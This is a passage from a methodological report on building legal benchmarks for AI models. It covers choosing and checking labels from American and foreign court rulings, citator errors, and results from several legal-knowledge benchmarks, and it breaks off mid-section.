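Accepting either answer to a yes-or-no question makes the item useless, because every model gets credit. Including such items raises all the scores and makes differences between models look smaller. Accepting either answer makes sense only if graders score the reasons instead. For instance, a grader could check whether a model that approves the warrant addresses the objection that Google must search every account. This measures the quality of legal argument without using the court's ruling as a label.

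The builder can also make the disagreement the answer, so that a model gets the mark only if it reports that the question is open and says which courts are on which side. This comes closest to what a careful lawyer would tell a client. These items need to be mixed with settled questions, or a model that reports a disagreement every time will get full marks. They also reward recall, because a model can't report a conflict between rulings it hasn't stored, however well it reasons, and models are least likely to have stored the obscure ones. The builder can fix this by putting excerpts from both opinions in the prompt. The item then measures whether the model can identify the conflict and tell if either opinion binds the court in the scenario.

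Naming the court and date seems best for most knowledge items because it keeps the answer clear without implying that the whole country agrees. Questions that test whether a model reports disagreement are also worth asking, but they should have a separate score because a model could do well on one kind and badly on the other.

### Checking whether a ruling is still good law

Lawyers look up the later history of a ruling in a citator, a database that links the ruling to every later decision that cites it and flags those that reversed, overruled or criticised it. The main American citators are Shepard's on LexisNexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. Editors, software or both classify how each later court treated the ruling. A red symbol usually warns that at least part of the ruling is no longer good law.

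Citators make many mistakes. *Evaluating Shepard's, KeyCite, and BCite for Case Validation Accuracy* (Hellyer, 2018) examined 357 pairs of cases in which at least one of the three citators had recorded that the later case treated the earlier one negatively. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds. The true rates could be higher, because the sample left out any negative treatment that all three had missed. Many of these mistakes concern criticism well short of overruling, so it doesn't follow that a third of overruled cases look sound. Still, a test builder should check more than one citator and read the later decisions.

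A clean citator result is even weaker evidence that an obscure ruling is still good law. Suppose a trial judge in Virginia relied on the Fourth Circuit's panel opinion in August 2024 and held that a geofence request was not a search. The Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie* removed the basis for that ruling, but the opinion wouldn't mention it, and a citator may not flag it if no later court ever cites it. The builder therefore has to check the precedents a ruling relied on as well as the ruling itself. Repeating these checks before each release of the test, and recording the date of the latest one beside every label, would catch many of the changes that a single check misses.

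*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing legal tests for treating the law as fixed. Its 1,127 multiple-choice questions cover how one piece of European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. The researchers could build these questions because the EU's official database records such links between acts. No comparable official record covers every American court's rulings, so test builders depend on commercial citators.

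Zhang and colleagues ran a simple test of whether AI models can identify overruled cases. They used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision expressly overruled the earlier one. The list came from the *Constitution Annotated*, a reference work that the Congressional Research Service maintains. Five models from 2025 received the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words, and answered three questions: which case or cases did it overrule, did it overrule the earlier case, and did the earlier case overrule it? The correct answer was always "true" for the second question and "false" for the third. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

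| Model | Name the overruled case | Confirm the overruling | Reject the impossible version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 42.4 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5 | 6.4 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8 | 11.9 | 91.9 |

Zhang and colleagues counted some answers as wrong because the model named only one of the two cases a decision overruled. In other answers, the model named a case that the opinion only discussed or did not mention. On the confirmation question, GPT-5 answered "false" 55 times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times. The researchers conclude that the models rely on shallow logic, such as comparing dates, instead of understanding the opinions.

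The results don't fully support that conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the overruled case far more often than it confirmed one already named in the question, which should have been easier. This suggests that the wording of the question, or the option to answer "unknown", caused many of its failures. The study had no test without the opinions, so its results can't show whether correct answers came from the opinions or from training data. Current models are far more capable and may do much better.

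Even so, the study covered the easiest kind of case, because it included only decisions in which a Supreme Court majority expressly overruled a precedent. The status of *Stone v. Graham*, which the Court has never expressly overruled, is harder to establish. GPT-5 was also less accurate on older decisions. It named the overruled case in 82% of decisions from 1954 onwards but in only 35% of those from before 1882, a group of just 17. A test builder who chose forgotten nineteenth-century rulings because models are unlikely to remember them, and relied on a model to identify overrulings, would be using it on the period where GPT-5 did worst.

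## What models know of constitutional courts outside the United States

A test builder looking for rulings that models don't recall could search foreign constitutional courts instead of American trial courts. Their rulings have far more authority than a trial judge's order, but a model trained mostly on English text may have learned little about them, depending on the court and the ruling.

Some foreign constitutional rulings are widely read outside their own countries. In *S v Makwanyane* (1995), South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down the death penalty, and in *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973), India's Supreme Court held that Parliament cannot amend away the constitution's basic structure. Both courts write in English, and law students in many countries read these cases. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court writes in German, but it publishes English translations of important decisions,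 and foreign scholars discuss them at length. Models have probably learned more about such rulings than about most American appellate decisions. These courts also issue many rulings that hardly anyone abroad reads.

### Language, publication and commentary

How much text about a foreign ruling reaches a model depends on the court's language, how much the court publishes, and how much people elsewhere write about it. These factors don't always go together. Ukraine's public register, the source for *UA-Legal-Bench* (2026), holds 99.5 million court decisions from 2006 to 2026. Anyone can collect Ukrainian rulings in bulk, but few people outside the country read or discuss them. The Czech Republic is similar on a smaller scale. *Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels* (2025), a study of search tools for Czech Constitutional Court decisions, compared a general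 model with one trained on about 30,000 cases. When a court publishes little, its rulings may be missing from a model's training data, but test builders may struggle to get them too.

*Place Matters* shows that models' legal knowledge varies by place even when the language is the same. It tested three models from late 2024 on the same 100 everyday legal problems, set in Los Angeles, London or Sydney, and asked for a relevant law and a summary of it. The models got the law at least partly wrong 45% of the time for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. The rates for major errors alone were 24%, 37% and 46%.

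One likely reason is that people write more about the law of bigger places. California has 39 million people, while New South Wales, the state around Sydney, has 8 million. When the models cited Australia's national employment statute, they made errors 39% of the time, but they got the New South Wales tenancy statute wrong all 32 times. How the law is organised may also matter. The models cited only 37 different laws for Los Angeles, where a few large codes cover most questions, but 78 for London and 62 for Sydney. The number of laws can't be the whole explanation, because the models cited fewer laws for Sydney than for London but made more errors. Only 1.4% of the answers relied on case law, so these figures are weak evidence of how models handle rulings. The models are also now two years old.

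No published study seems to separate the three factors for constitutional rulings. Comparing German decisions that have an official English translation with those that don't would not separate them, because the court translates the decisions it considers important, and those attract more commentary even without a translation.

### The Colombian benchmark

Colombia's Constitutional Court publishes in Spanish, one of the most widely used languages online, so a shortage of text in the language can't alone explain weak results there. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions in ten areas of law, including 134 questions on constitutional law. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and three specialists reviewed them. Nobody measured how often two specialists working separately would agree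 on an answer.

The models worked in Spanish, without search tools, and each prompt told them to answer as an expert in Colombian law. The test had 305 multiple-choice questions with four options, 682 short-answer questions, and 55 longer case problems. Multiple-choice accuracy ranged from 0.577 for Cohere's Command R to 0.905 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.25 for guessing. On the written answers, GPT-5.4 had the highest correctness score, 0.451.

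GPT-5.4's 45% on the written questions comes from two AI judges that compared each answer with an expert's model answer, so it isn't the share of questions the model got right. Three-quarters of the score depended on how far the factual claims in the two answers overlapped, and a correct answer could lose marks for adding true details that the expert had left out. When a legal expert and two students checked 323 answers by hand, they considered 41.8% useful to a practising lawyer. A separate AI judge had put the figure at 8.8%. The written answers were clearly weak, but how weak depends on who marks them.

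In a subset of 350 questions, the models cited 5,140 numbered legal provisions. Of these citations, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% were to real provisions that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% were to provisions that didn't exist. Accuracy ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for one of Nvidia's Nemotron models. GPT-5.4 also graded the citations, though human checkers agreed with 91% of its flags on wrong citations.

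Seven of the ten hardest written questions required a single exact fact. The lowest score, 0.04, was for naming the judge who wrote ruling T-256 of 2025, about a constitutional complaint against Meta. The models scored 0.07 on naming the judges who wrote T-323 of 2024, a leading ruling on the use of AI by judges, and T-426 of 2003. Since T-426 is more than twenty years old, recency can't explain every failure.

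These results are weaker evidence of obscurity than they seem. Dahl and colleagues found that GPT-4 named the wrong author even for 80% of US Supreme Court opinions, which are well known. A model that cannot name a ruling's author may still correctly identify the winner. The question about SU-167 of 2023, a ruling on compensation claims against the state, is more relevant to a test builder because it tested knowledge of the core holding, and the models averaged only 0.09. But this is a single question about a recent ruling, and the benchmark did not sample rulings at random.

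### What the gap between formats means for item writers

The multiple-choice and written scores use different scales, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. The formats also test different things. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, so a model may recognise it or rule out the other options without being able to state the rule. A yes-or-no question, such as "Did the search violate the constitution?", is even easier to guess.

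To test whether a model recalls a ruling, the builder should ask for a written statement of the holding, because multiple choice would make recall look better than it is. A marker should look for a few specific points, such as who won and why, because an overall similarity score rewards qualities other than correctness. In the Colombian study, longer answers tended to score higher, and whether an answer stayed on topic was almost unrelated to whether it was correct.

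Multiple choice works better for ranking models. The order of the 15 models was nearly the same in both formats (a rank correlation of 0.94). But agreement among models is not a reliable sign that a label is wrong, because when models missed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of all 15 models had an accuracy of 0.843, lower than that of the best model alone.

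### Thai law from memory

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Colombian results, but newer models have since overtaken them. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested much more recent models on Thai law, in a language with far less text online than Spanish. It has 1,670 questions based on the decisions of three Thai courts, including 50 from the Constitutional Court, and keeps 500 questions private for a public ranking of 33 models. Three AI models marked each answer from 0 to 10 using the Thai Bar Council's scheme, which gives at most 4 points if the verdict is wrong.

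The models answered once from memory, once with a search tool, and once with the legal provisions the court relied on. The table gives the range of scores without search.

| Models | From memory | With the court's provisions |
|---|---|---|
| 13 proprietary models | 2.91–7.40 | 5.36–8.04 |
| 20 open-weight models | 0.95–3.92 | 1.90–6.38 |

Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40, higher than any open-weight model scored even with the search tool, and invented none of the 6,157 provisions it cited. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, the weakest model on this measure, invented 53% of its citations. A test builder who chose Thai cases on the assumption that models don't know Thai law would have been right about most open-weight models but wrong about the leading proprietary ones.

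The Thai questions came from published decisions, though, so a high score from memory could reflect knowledge of the statutes, recall of the case itself, or both. The test builder still has to check each ruling separately, as with American cases.

### Applying the wrong country's law

A model may score low on foreign items because it applies American law, not because it lacks knowledge of foreign law. Suppose an item describes a man who tells a public meeting that the Holocaust never happened, and asks whether the state may punish him. A model that answers "no" and explains the First Amendment correctly has reasoned well about American law, but its answer is wrong in Germany, where the Federal Constitutional Court held in 1994 that the constitution does not protect Holocaust denial as free expression.

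Such mistakes are likely when the question doesn't name a country. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts in English and Mandarin Chinese that named no place, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression". Without further instructions, many answers stayed general or compared several countries. When the researchers told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts relied on American law, and 53.3% of those to Chinese prompts relied on Chinese law. All seven models, American and Chinese, showed the same pattern.

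A yes-or-no test item also requires a single answer, so it can lead to the same mistake. A builder who removes names to hide a case's identity may accidentally make the mistake more likely by also removing the only clues to the country.

Models answer much more accurately when the question names the country, at least in ordinary private and criminal law. In *CROSSLEX*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote fact patterns that fit the law of China, California and Germany equally well. In one, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership, and each place has different rules on whether the contract holds. The three tasks were to answer under one named legal system, to pick the correct set of conclusions for all three, and to match each system to its conclusion. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the stronger models.

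| Model | One system named | Pick the correct set | Match each system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models have often learned the right conclusions but attach them to the wrong legal system. The low scores in the last column may exaggerate this problem. The researchers kept only questions on which GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed, and lawyers then confirmed the answers. Oddly, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, newer versions of two of those models, failed more than half of the matching questions. GPT-5.6's scores also suggest that when it missed a question, it usually got all three systems wrong. If it had only swapped two, the third would have been correct. Trouble with the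 answer format might explain some of the drop.

The near-perfect scores in the first column are less impressive because the same filter removed questions that confused the models doing the filtering. *CROSSLEX* also has no constitutional questions. The Colombian prompts all said which country's law applied, but the models still cited the wrong provision almost half the time. They could have made some of those errors by applying neighbouring countries' rules, but Manrique and colleagues did not check for that.

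### Supplying the law in the prompt

A builder can separate these explanations by running each item in three versions. The first leaves out the country, the second names it, and the third also includes the relevant constitutional text. If naming Germany corrects the answer about Holocaust denial, the model had applied another country's law. If only the text corrects it, the model hadn't learned the German rule or had recalled it wrongly. If the answer is still wrong, the model may have failed to apply the text, or the text may not settle the question.

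The Thai results show the value of the third version. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored about 3.8 from memory and 6.38 with the court's provisions, so missing knowledge had caused much of its trouble. Claude Fable 5.1 had little to gain, since no model scored above 8.04 with the provisions. Several open-weight models stayed below 3 even with the provisions, which suggests trouble applying them.

Giving a model the text of a constitution will probably help it less than giving it a statute. Article 5 of Germany's constitution protects the expression of opinions and allows "general laws" to limit it, but it doesn't mention the Holocaust. Much of what constitutional rights mean comes from court rulings, so the builder should add a short summary of the precedents that predate the case. Including the whole chapter on rights is also better than including only the article the court relied on, because singling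 out that article gives the model part of the answer.

A model given the text of a law needs the version in force when the court ruled. Of the 2,025 rulings Thailand's Constitutional Court has issued since 1998, 62.4% cite law that has since changed, in large part because the country replaced its constitution in 2007 and again in 2017. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models either the current text or the original. The current text lowered their scores by 0.25 points when parliament had amended the law and by 0.79 when the law no longer existed. Amendments that changed only the wording made no difference.

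### What translation adds and distorts

Translating a foreign ruling into English lets more people check the item and makes it usable with models that handle the original language badly. Translation, like any rewording, may also make a model less likely to recall the judgment.

But translation can also push a model towards American law, judging by the audit of English and Chinese prompts, so the translated item has to name the country. In Colombia, anyone can bring a *tutela*, a fast court action to protect a fundamental right. Translating this as "injunction" may lead the model to apply American conditions for injunctions, such as irreparable harm. Some arguments depend on a law's exact words. One German ruling that Ringe quotes refers to a statute on the "redetermination" of an election result, and writing "recount" instead would change the meaning.

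A bilingual lawyer should therefore compare the translation with the original, and the builder should test the model in both languages with the same legal text supplied. A difference in scores would show that the language version matters, but not whether the language or the translator caused the difference. Wang and Suresh acknowledge the same limit, because their English and Chinese prompts differed in wording as well as language.

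### Tests built on constitutional court rulings

Two studies have used real rulings by European constitutional courts, though neither measured what models recall. The older one, *Legal Minds, Algorithmic Decisions* (Bignotti and Camassa, 2024), used 17 rulings of Italy's Constitutional Court from 1975 to 2023 on subjects such as abortion, surrogacy and assisted suicide. The researchers gave GPT-4 the facts of each case and asked it to take a position based on the constitution. They then used a language model trained to tell similar legal arguments from opposing ones to measure how far GPT-4's arguments were from those of the court, the state and the people challenging the law. A distance of 0 means a perfect match.

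GPT-4's arguments were closest to the challengers', with an average distance of 0.23, compared with 0.41 for the court's and 0.66 for the state's. Bignotti and Camassa see this as a preference for progressive readings of the constitution. But the facts they gave GPT-4 included the constitutional question as the challengers had framed it. Even a shortened version, meant to remove the parties' opinions, kept that framing, so GPT-4 may have been developing the argument in its prompt.

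The study compared GPT-4's arguments with the court's and did not score its answers as right or wrong, but the results suggest a risk for tests that do. GPT-4's arguments were close to the court's when the challenge succeeded (a distance of 0.17) and much further away when it failed (0.53). A test set of mostly successful challenges would therefore overstate such a model's ability. The large distance in failed challenges also makes it unlikely that GPT-4 was simply repeating the court's reasoning from memory, although several of these rulings are famous in Italy.

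Ringe's German benchmark measures how well models read a court's reasoning, using 28 decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court. Four models from 2026 classified sentences from the decisions by type of argument, such as arguments from a law's wording, its purpose, its place among other provisions, or the legislature's intentions. Average F1 scores ranged from 70.4 to 79.2 out of 100. The models were best at spotting arguments from wording (82.9 on average) and worst at arguments from a law's place among other provisions (58.4), partly because they treated any mention of a second provision as such an argument. One doctoral student in law labelled all the sentences, so it is unknown how often another lawyer would have disagreed.

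The models could read the court's text, so their scores don't depend on recalling the decisions. The benchmark also covers less constitutional law than its source suggests. Ringe counted a sentence as interpretation only if it gave the meaning of a particular provision. This excludes sentences that only assess whether a law is compatible with the constitution, though a constitutional test item would normally take its label from them.

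## What authority a foreign constitutional ruling has as an answer

No court in Colombia can overrule the Constitutional Court on what the Colombian constitution means, even when the ruling is little read, whereas several courts could overrule the trial judge in *State v. Pell*. The third premise therefore seems to hold for foreign constitutional rulings, because a model may know little about a ruling that still settles the law. But these rulings have authority only in their own country, and some bind only the people in the case. In a few countries, courts also disagree about which of them has final authority.

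### Final at home, without force abroad

A ruling on one country's constitution doesn't bind courts that apply another's and is at most persuasive authority. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court noted that nearly every other country had stopped executing people for crimes they committed as children, but it treated this only as support for a conclusion it had drawn from American law.

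Suppose a set of Colombian constitutional items includes a case in which a health insurer refuses to pay for a cancer patient's treatment, and the patient brings a *tutela*, which a judge must decide within ten days. A translator's note in Moreno Machado's *Constitutional Court and “Tutela” Legal Action in Colombia* (2025) lists medical care and education among the rights that people enforce this way, including against private parties. The US Constitution gives no general right to medical care and mostly restrains the government, so the American answer would be different. A model that gets 95% of the set right, including this item, could still wrongly apply the same rule in Ohio, and a model that fails the item might still know American constitutional law very well.

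The 95% does show that the model can read a dispute, pick out the facts that matter and apply Colombian rules to them, and some of that skill should carry over. Manrique and colleagues found that models ranked in largely the same order across ten areas of Colombian law, but their scores varied more. Average multiple-choice accuracy ranged from 71% in procedural and administrative law to 81% in labour law, so even within one country, a score in one area was only a rough guide to the score in another. A ranking of models is therefore more likely than a score to transfer from Colombia to the United States. Manrique and colleagues also warn that findings in English don't automatically hold for legal practice in Spanish, and the same caution applies to using findings in Spanish for legal practice in English.

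Transfer is more plausible when the builder supplies the law. If a model reads the Colombian rule on public protest and then refuses a mayor's order to violate it, the model has put a constitutional rule above an instruction. That is some evidence of how it would treat an American rule it had just read, but not that it would notice unaided that an American mayor's order violates the First Amendment. A builder could measure transfer by running the same models on matched sets from both countries, but no published study seems to have done this for constitutional items.

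### Whom a ruling binds

A final ruling may not bind everyone, even in its own country. Colombia's Constitutional Court gives each ruling a letter code. C rulings decide whether a law is constitutional, and T rulings decide individual *tutela* cases. SU rulings also come from *tutela* cases, but the full court issues them to settle a point on which earlier rulings differed. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has two senates of eight judges each, and each senate forms three-judge chambers for routine work. The table compares the main kinds of decision.

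| Decision | Judges | Whom the result binds |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia: C | Full court of nine | Everyone |
| Colombia: SU | Full court of nine | The parties, unless the court extends it |
| Colombia: T | Usually three | The parties, unless the court extends it |
| Germany: senate ruling on a statute | Eight | Everyone, with the force of law |
| Germany: senate ruling on one official act | Eight | State bodies and courts, generally in that case only |
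| Germany: chamber ruling for the complainant | Three, unanimous | State bodies and courts, generally in that case only |
| Germany: chamber refusal to take a case | Three, unanimous | Nobody; the earlier decision simply stands |

C rulings are the safest Colombian source for a label about what a law may do. T and SU rulings are also useful because their effects can extend beyond the parties. Moreno Machado explains that the court can extend a result to all similar cases (*inter pares*) or to other people in the same affected group (*inter comunis*), but must say so in its orders. According to the Corte Constitucional's *T-292/06*, the core reasoning of a *tutela* ruling also binds judges in later cases, so that people in the same position get the same treatment.

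The builder still has to find out what the court decided. In SU-155 of 2023, a public hospital had taken more than 17 hours to carry out an abdominal scan, and the patient's side sought compensation. The Constitutional Court set aside the judgment of the Council of State, the highest administrative court, because that court had assessed the evidence improperly and had not considered whether the delay was negligent. The ruling therefore provides a label for whether the Council of State's judgment violated due process, but not for whether the hospital was negligent.

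In Germany, section 31(1) of the Federal Constitutional Court Act makes the court's decisions binding on all courts and public authorities. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Effect of decisions* adds that this binding effect generally covers only the case at hand. Section 31(2) gives some decisions, chiefly those on whether legislation is constitutional, the force of law for everyone. Only a senate can strike down a statute. A chamber can rule for a complainant only if a senate has already settled the constitutional question and the complaint is clearly justified. The authority of the chamber's ruling therefore comes from the earlier decision, just as the *Pell* judge relied on *Rodriguez*. Chambers refuse most complaints, often without giving reasons. A builder who recorded every refusal in the court's database as "no violation" would repeat the mistake of labelling American cases by who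 won.

The two countries also differ on when a ruling takes effect. In Colombia, a decision that strikes down a law normally applies only to the future, according to the Corte Constitucional's *SU037/19*. In Germany, a void law is treated as if parliament had never passed it. The German court can also declare a law incompatible with the constitution but leave it in force for a time. It did this in April 2018 with the outdated property values behind a local tax, which authorities could keep using until the end of 2024. An AI agent that calculated a 2023 tax bill under the old rules would have been applying an unconstitutional law with the court's permission. The correct label for a knowledge item about those rules is therefore "unconstitutional", but it would be wrong to require the agent to refuse in a conduct item.

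### Kenya: three courts and one bill

In 2020 supporters of Kenya's president proposed a bill of 74 constitutional amendments, called the Building Bridges Initiative. They used the popular initiative, a procedure that lets citizens propose amendments by collecting a million signatures. In May 2021 five High Court judges stopped the bill in *Ndii & others v Attorney General & others* (2021). One of their reasons was the basic structure doctrine, the idea from India's *Kesavananda* ruling that ordinary amendment cannot alter a constitution's core. In August the Court of Appeal agreed by five votes to two. JURIST's *Kenya appellate court affirms high court judgment invalidating constitutional amendment bill* (2021) reports that the appeal court also applied the doctrine.

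In March 2022, the Supreme Court also held the bill unconstitutional, but it rejected some of the lower courts' reasons. According to Ombati in the *Nairobi Law Monthly*, its main holdings were that the basic structure doctrine does not apply in Kenya, that a president cannot start a popular initiative, and that one schedule of the bill had not had enough public participation.

The label for "Was the bill constitutional?" has been "no" since May 2021, but the label for "Does the basic structure doctrine limit amendments in Kenya?" has changed. In September 2021, a test builder could have labelled the second question "yes" on the authority of two courts, the second of which had upheld the first, and that label would have been wrong seven months later. The defensible label is now "no", assuming the highest court's latest decision settles the matter.

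The partial reversal also affects tests that score reasons. A model that calls the bill void because it would have destroyed the constitution's basic structure gives the right result for a reason that Kenyan law no longer accepts. A model might make that mistake by repeating the two earlier judgments, or by applying India's doctrine to Kenya.

### Poland: a final ruling from a disputed court

Article 190 of Poland's constitution makes the judgments of its Constitutional Tribunal final and binding on everyone, but who sits on the Tribunal is disputed. In October 2015 parliament filled three seats, and in December a newly elected parliament chose three other people for the same seats. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Rule of law* (2025), a press release on case C-448/23, says that the Tribunal itself held the December elections unconstitutional, but the three people chosen that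 month took up the posts anyway. A year later, the judges were given a few hours' notice of a meeting to nominate candidates for the Tribunal's president. One judge was absent, and eight of the 14 present refused to vote.

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with the consequences in *Xero Flor v. Poland* (2021). A company that grew turf wanted full compensation for damage by wild animals and complained to the Tribunal about the rules that limited it. One of the three disputed judges sat on the panel that ended the case. The European Court held that the company had not had a hearing before a "tribunal established by law". Few people would otherwise have heard of the complaint, and the Tribunal's decision on it is the kind of little-known ruling that a test builder might collect. The facts and legal reasoning don't reveal the defect in the panel, so the builder would have to check the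 judges' names.

In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice went further in C-448/23. It held that the appointments of the three judges and the president meant the Tribunal as a whole was not an independent and impartial tribunal under EU law. Wojciech Sadurski, a legal scholar, told Courthouse News that the decision weakens the authority of the Tribunal's past rulings.

One possible test item is "Does the Polish constitution allow a law that permits abortion because of a severe foetal abnormality?" The Tribunal answered "no" in October 2020, in its best-known decision of these years, with the disputed judges taking part. Their participation raises the question of whether a test should count "no" as correct.

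The argument for counting the ruling starts from the text of Article 190, which makes no exception for improperly appointed judges. Neither European court has authority to interpret the Polish constitution, and they ruled on whether the Tribunal met European standards, not on whether it read the constitution correctly. The ruling also led Polish hospitals to stop performing these abortions. Finally, a test builder who discards rulings from courts that seem compromised may end up discarding the ones whose results they dislike.

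However, the appointments broke Polish rules as well as European ones, according to the Tribunal's own decisions of December 2015. If finality were enough to make a ruling the correct answer, a government could change the answers to a constitutional test by changing the judges. This matters most for conduct items, which test whether an AI system would help officials get around the constitution. Labels from a captured court would reward the system for helping them. A ruling is also better evidence of the ground truth when the court is independent, because a judge who depends on the government has a reason to agree with it whatever the constitution requires.

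The objections are stronger, at least when an item is about what the constitution requires. "No" is a defensible label for "How did the Tribunal rule in 2020?", because it assumes only that the record is accurate. Using "No" as an answer about the constitution itself also assumes that the ruling's formal finality cures the defects in the judges' appointments, and the Tribunal's own 2015 decisions count against that. A test builder can avoid the problem by using Polish rulings from before December 2015.

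The builder should fix a rule for excluding courts before reading any outcomes, so that the outcomes don't influence the choice. One possible rule is to exclude any court that has been found not to be independent by an international court whose authority the country has accepted. Poland's constitutional court meets that condition twice. But many countries have accepted no such court's authority, so the rule would not exclude a captured constitutional court there, and the builder would need the judgment of local lawyers instead.

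Apart from the dispute over appointments, C-448/23 concerned whether EU law prevails over a national constitution. In 2021 the Tribunal had declared parts of the EU treaties, as interpreted by the Court of Justice, contrary to the Polish constitution. Wahl (2026), in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*, summarises the Court of Justice's reply that national constitutional courts cannot override EU law by appealing to constitutional identity or by ruling that the EU has exceeded its powers. Yet Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, whose independence is not in serious doubt, ruled in 2020 that the EU had exceeded its powers in a case about the European Central Bank. A test item about which law prevails must therefore specify whether the answer should be given under the national constitution or under EU law, whichever country is involved.

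### Turkey: a final ruling that another court refused to follow

The lawyer Can Atalay was in prison after a conviction over the 2013 Gezi Park protests when voters elected him to Turkey's parliament in May 2023. He argued that parliamentary immunity required his release. In September the Court of Cassation, the highest court for criminal cases, upheld his conviction. On 25 October the Constitutional Court found that keeping him in prison violated his right to liberty and his right to stand for election and engage in political activity.

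The trial court in Istanbul did not release Atalay and sent the file to the Court of Cassation, which refused to comply with the Constitutional Court's ruling. The Court of Cassation says in an English text (2024) that there was no decision it had to implement under Article 153 of the constitution. It also filed criminal complaints against the nine Constitutional Court judges who had voted in Atalay's favor, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Rule of Arbitrariness as the New Constitutional Order in Turkey*.

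The Constitutional Court ruled for Atalay again in December. The Turkish Constitutional Court's *Press Release concerning the Judgment Finding a Violation* (2023) points out that Article 153 makes its judgments binding on all legislative, executive and judicial bodies, without exception. No other authority may review the court's finding of a violation. On 3 January 2024, the Court of Cassation refused for a second time to follow the ruling. According to Duvar English's *Top Turkish appeals court ignores Constitutional Court ruling*, the Court of Cassation argued that it does not rank below the Constitutional Court and may decide for itself whether to comply with rulings on individual complaints.

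A builder could write, "A politician wins a seat in parliament while appealing against a conviction. Did keeping this politician in prison violate the Turkish constitution?" The defensible label is "yes", assuming Article 153 settles which court prevails. That article expressly covers the judiciary, and the Court of Cassation's claim to equal rank doesn't overcome this. The claim has some basis, because the constitution makes that court the last instance for ordinary criminal judgments. The Polish difficulty doesn't arise in the same way, because the objection here is to what the Constitutional Court did, not to how its judges were appointed.

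For the question "Would the politician have gone free?", the label is "no", because the courts that controlled the release refused to order it. That label is a poor fit for the constitutional question, though someone who thinks the law is whatever courts actually enforce might prefer it there too. On that view, any official could make a violation lawful by ignoring the ruling against it, and a compliance test would have nothing to measure.

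The case also shows how specific a conduct item has to be. An AI agent in the prison office couldn't properly release a prisoner without a court order, so it would be unfair to mark the agent wrong for not doing so. A better item puts the agent in the trial court, where a judge tells it to draft an order sending the case to the Court of Cassation. The Constitutional Court addressed exactly that step in its December judgment and stated that the trial court had to handle the retrial itself, so it takes little further inference to conclude that the agent should object.

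### The work behind a foreign label

These cases took years of litigation and much commentary to sort out. For an obscure ruling, the builder has to do much of the same work alone, starting with finding people who know the country's law. Manrique and colleagues, a Colombian team, received 1,084 questions, rejected 42 and edited 971 of the remaining 1,042 at least once. Most of the ten areas of law had a single specialist reviewer. Even so, one multiple-choice option read "thirty percent (10%)", and two of the hardest questions depended on a document that nobody had given the models. A foreign builder working from translations will probably need to make more corrections than they did.

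The rulings can also be very long. The Kenyan Court of Appeal's judgment on the Building Bridges bill has 1,089 pages and seven separate opinions, according to *BBI Appeal* (2021). Summaries are quicker to read but contain errors. African Law Matters' *Basic Structure and Tiered Amendment Processes* dates the Supreme Court's judgment to 5 April 2022, while Kenya Law (2023) lists it under 31 March. The citation in Ombati's article gives the year as 2021, before the Supreme Court had decided the appeal. A five-day error is harmless in most test items, but a wrong citation can lead a checker to a different document.

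Official English texts are useful but limited. Germany's court translates only its important decisions, so a builder looking for obscure German rulings will usually have to pay for a translation. The English version of the Federal Constitutional Court Act includes a warning that the German text may be more current, and the latest amendment it lists is from November 2019 (Federal Constitutional Court). The Turkish court's English press release on Atalay and the Luxembourg court's on Poland are both marked as having no binding effect. A builder can use a press release to find a case but should take the label from the judgment.

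The constitution may change after the ruling. A 1990 German decision on the right to asylum interprets a sentence that parliament replaced with a much narrower provision in 1993, so a test item based on the decision needs the older text.

Constitutional courts can also depart from their own rulings without an appeal. In 2006, Colombia's Constitutional Court held in C-355 that the state could not punish abortion in three situations. In 2022, it extended this to any abortion in the first 24 weeks in C-055. A test label based on the 2006 ruling, that the state could punish abortion in all other situations, would have been correct for almost sixteen years.

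A court sometimes annuls one of its own judgments. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia SU023/18* (2018) records that the court annulled its ruling T-022 of 2010 in June 2012 and decided the case afresh in April 2018. For nearly six years, a test builder who had copied the label from the 2010 text would have been relying on an annulled ruling that had not yet been replaced. A foreign label therefore needs a date and regular checks, just as an American one does, and the person checking must be able to read the court's later decisions in its own language.

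## Weighing memorized answers against wrong labels

Using obscure rulings instead of famous ones lowers the risk that a model has memorized the answers but raises the risk that the labels are wrong. Both problems distort the score, and for yes-or-no items a short formula puts them on the same scale.

### One formula for both problems

The formula uses three numbers:

- *a* is the model's accuracy when it reasons, measured against the ground truth.
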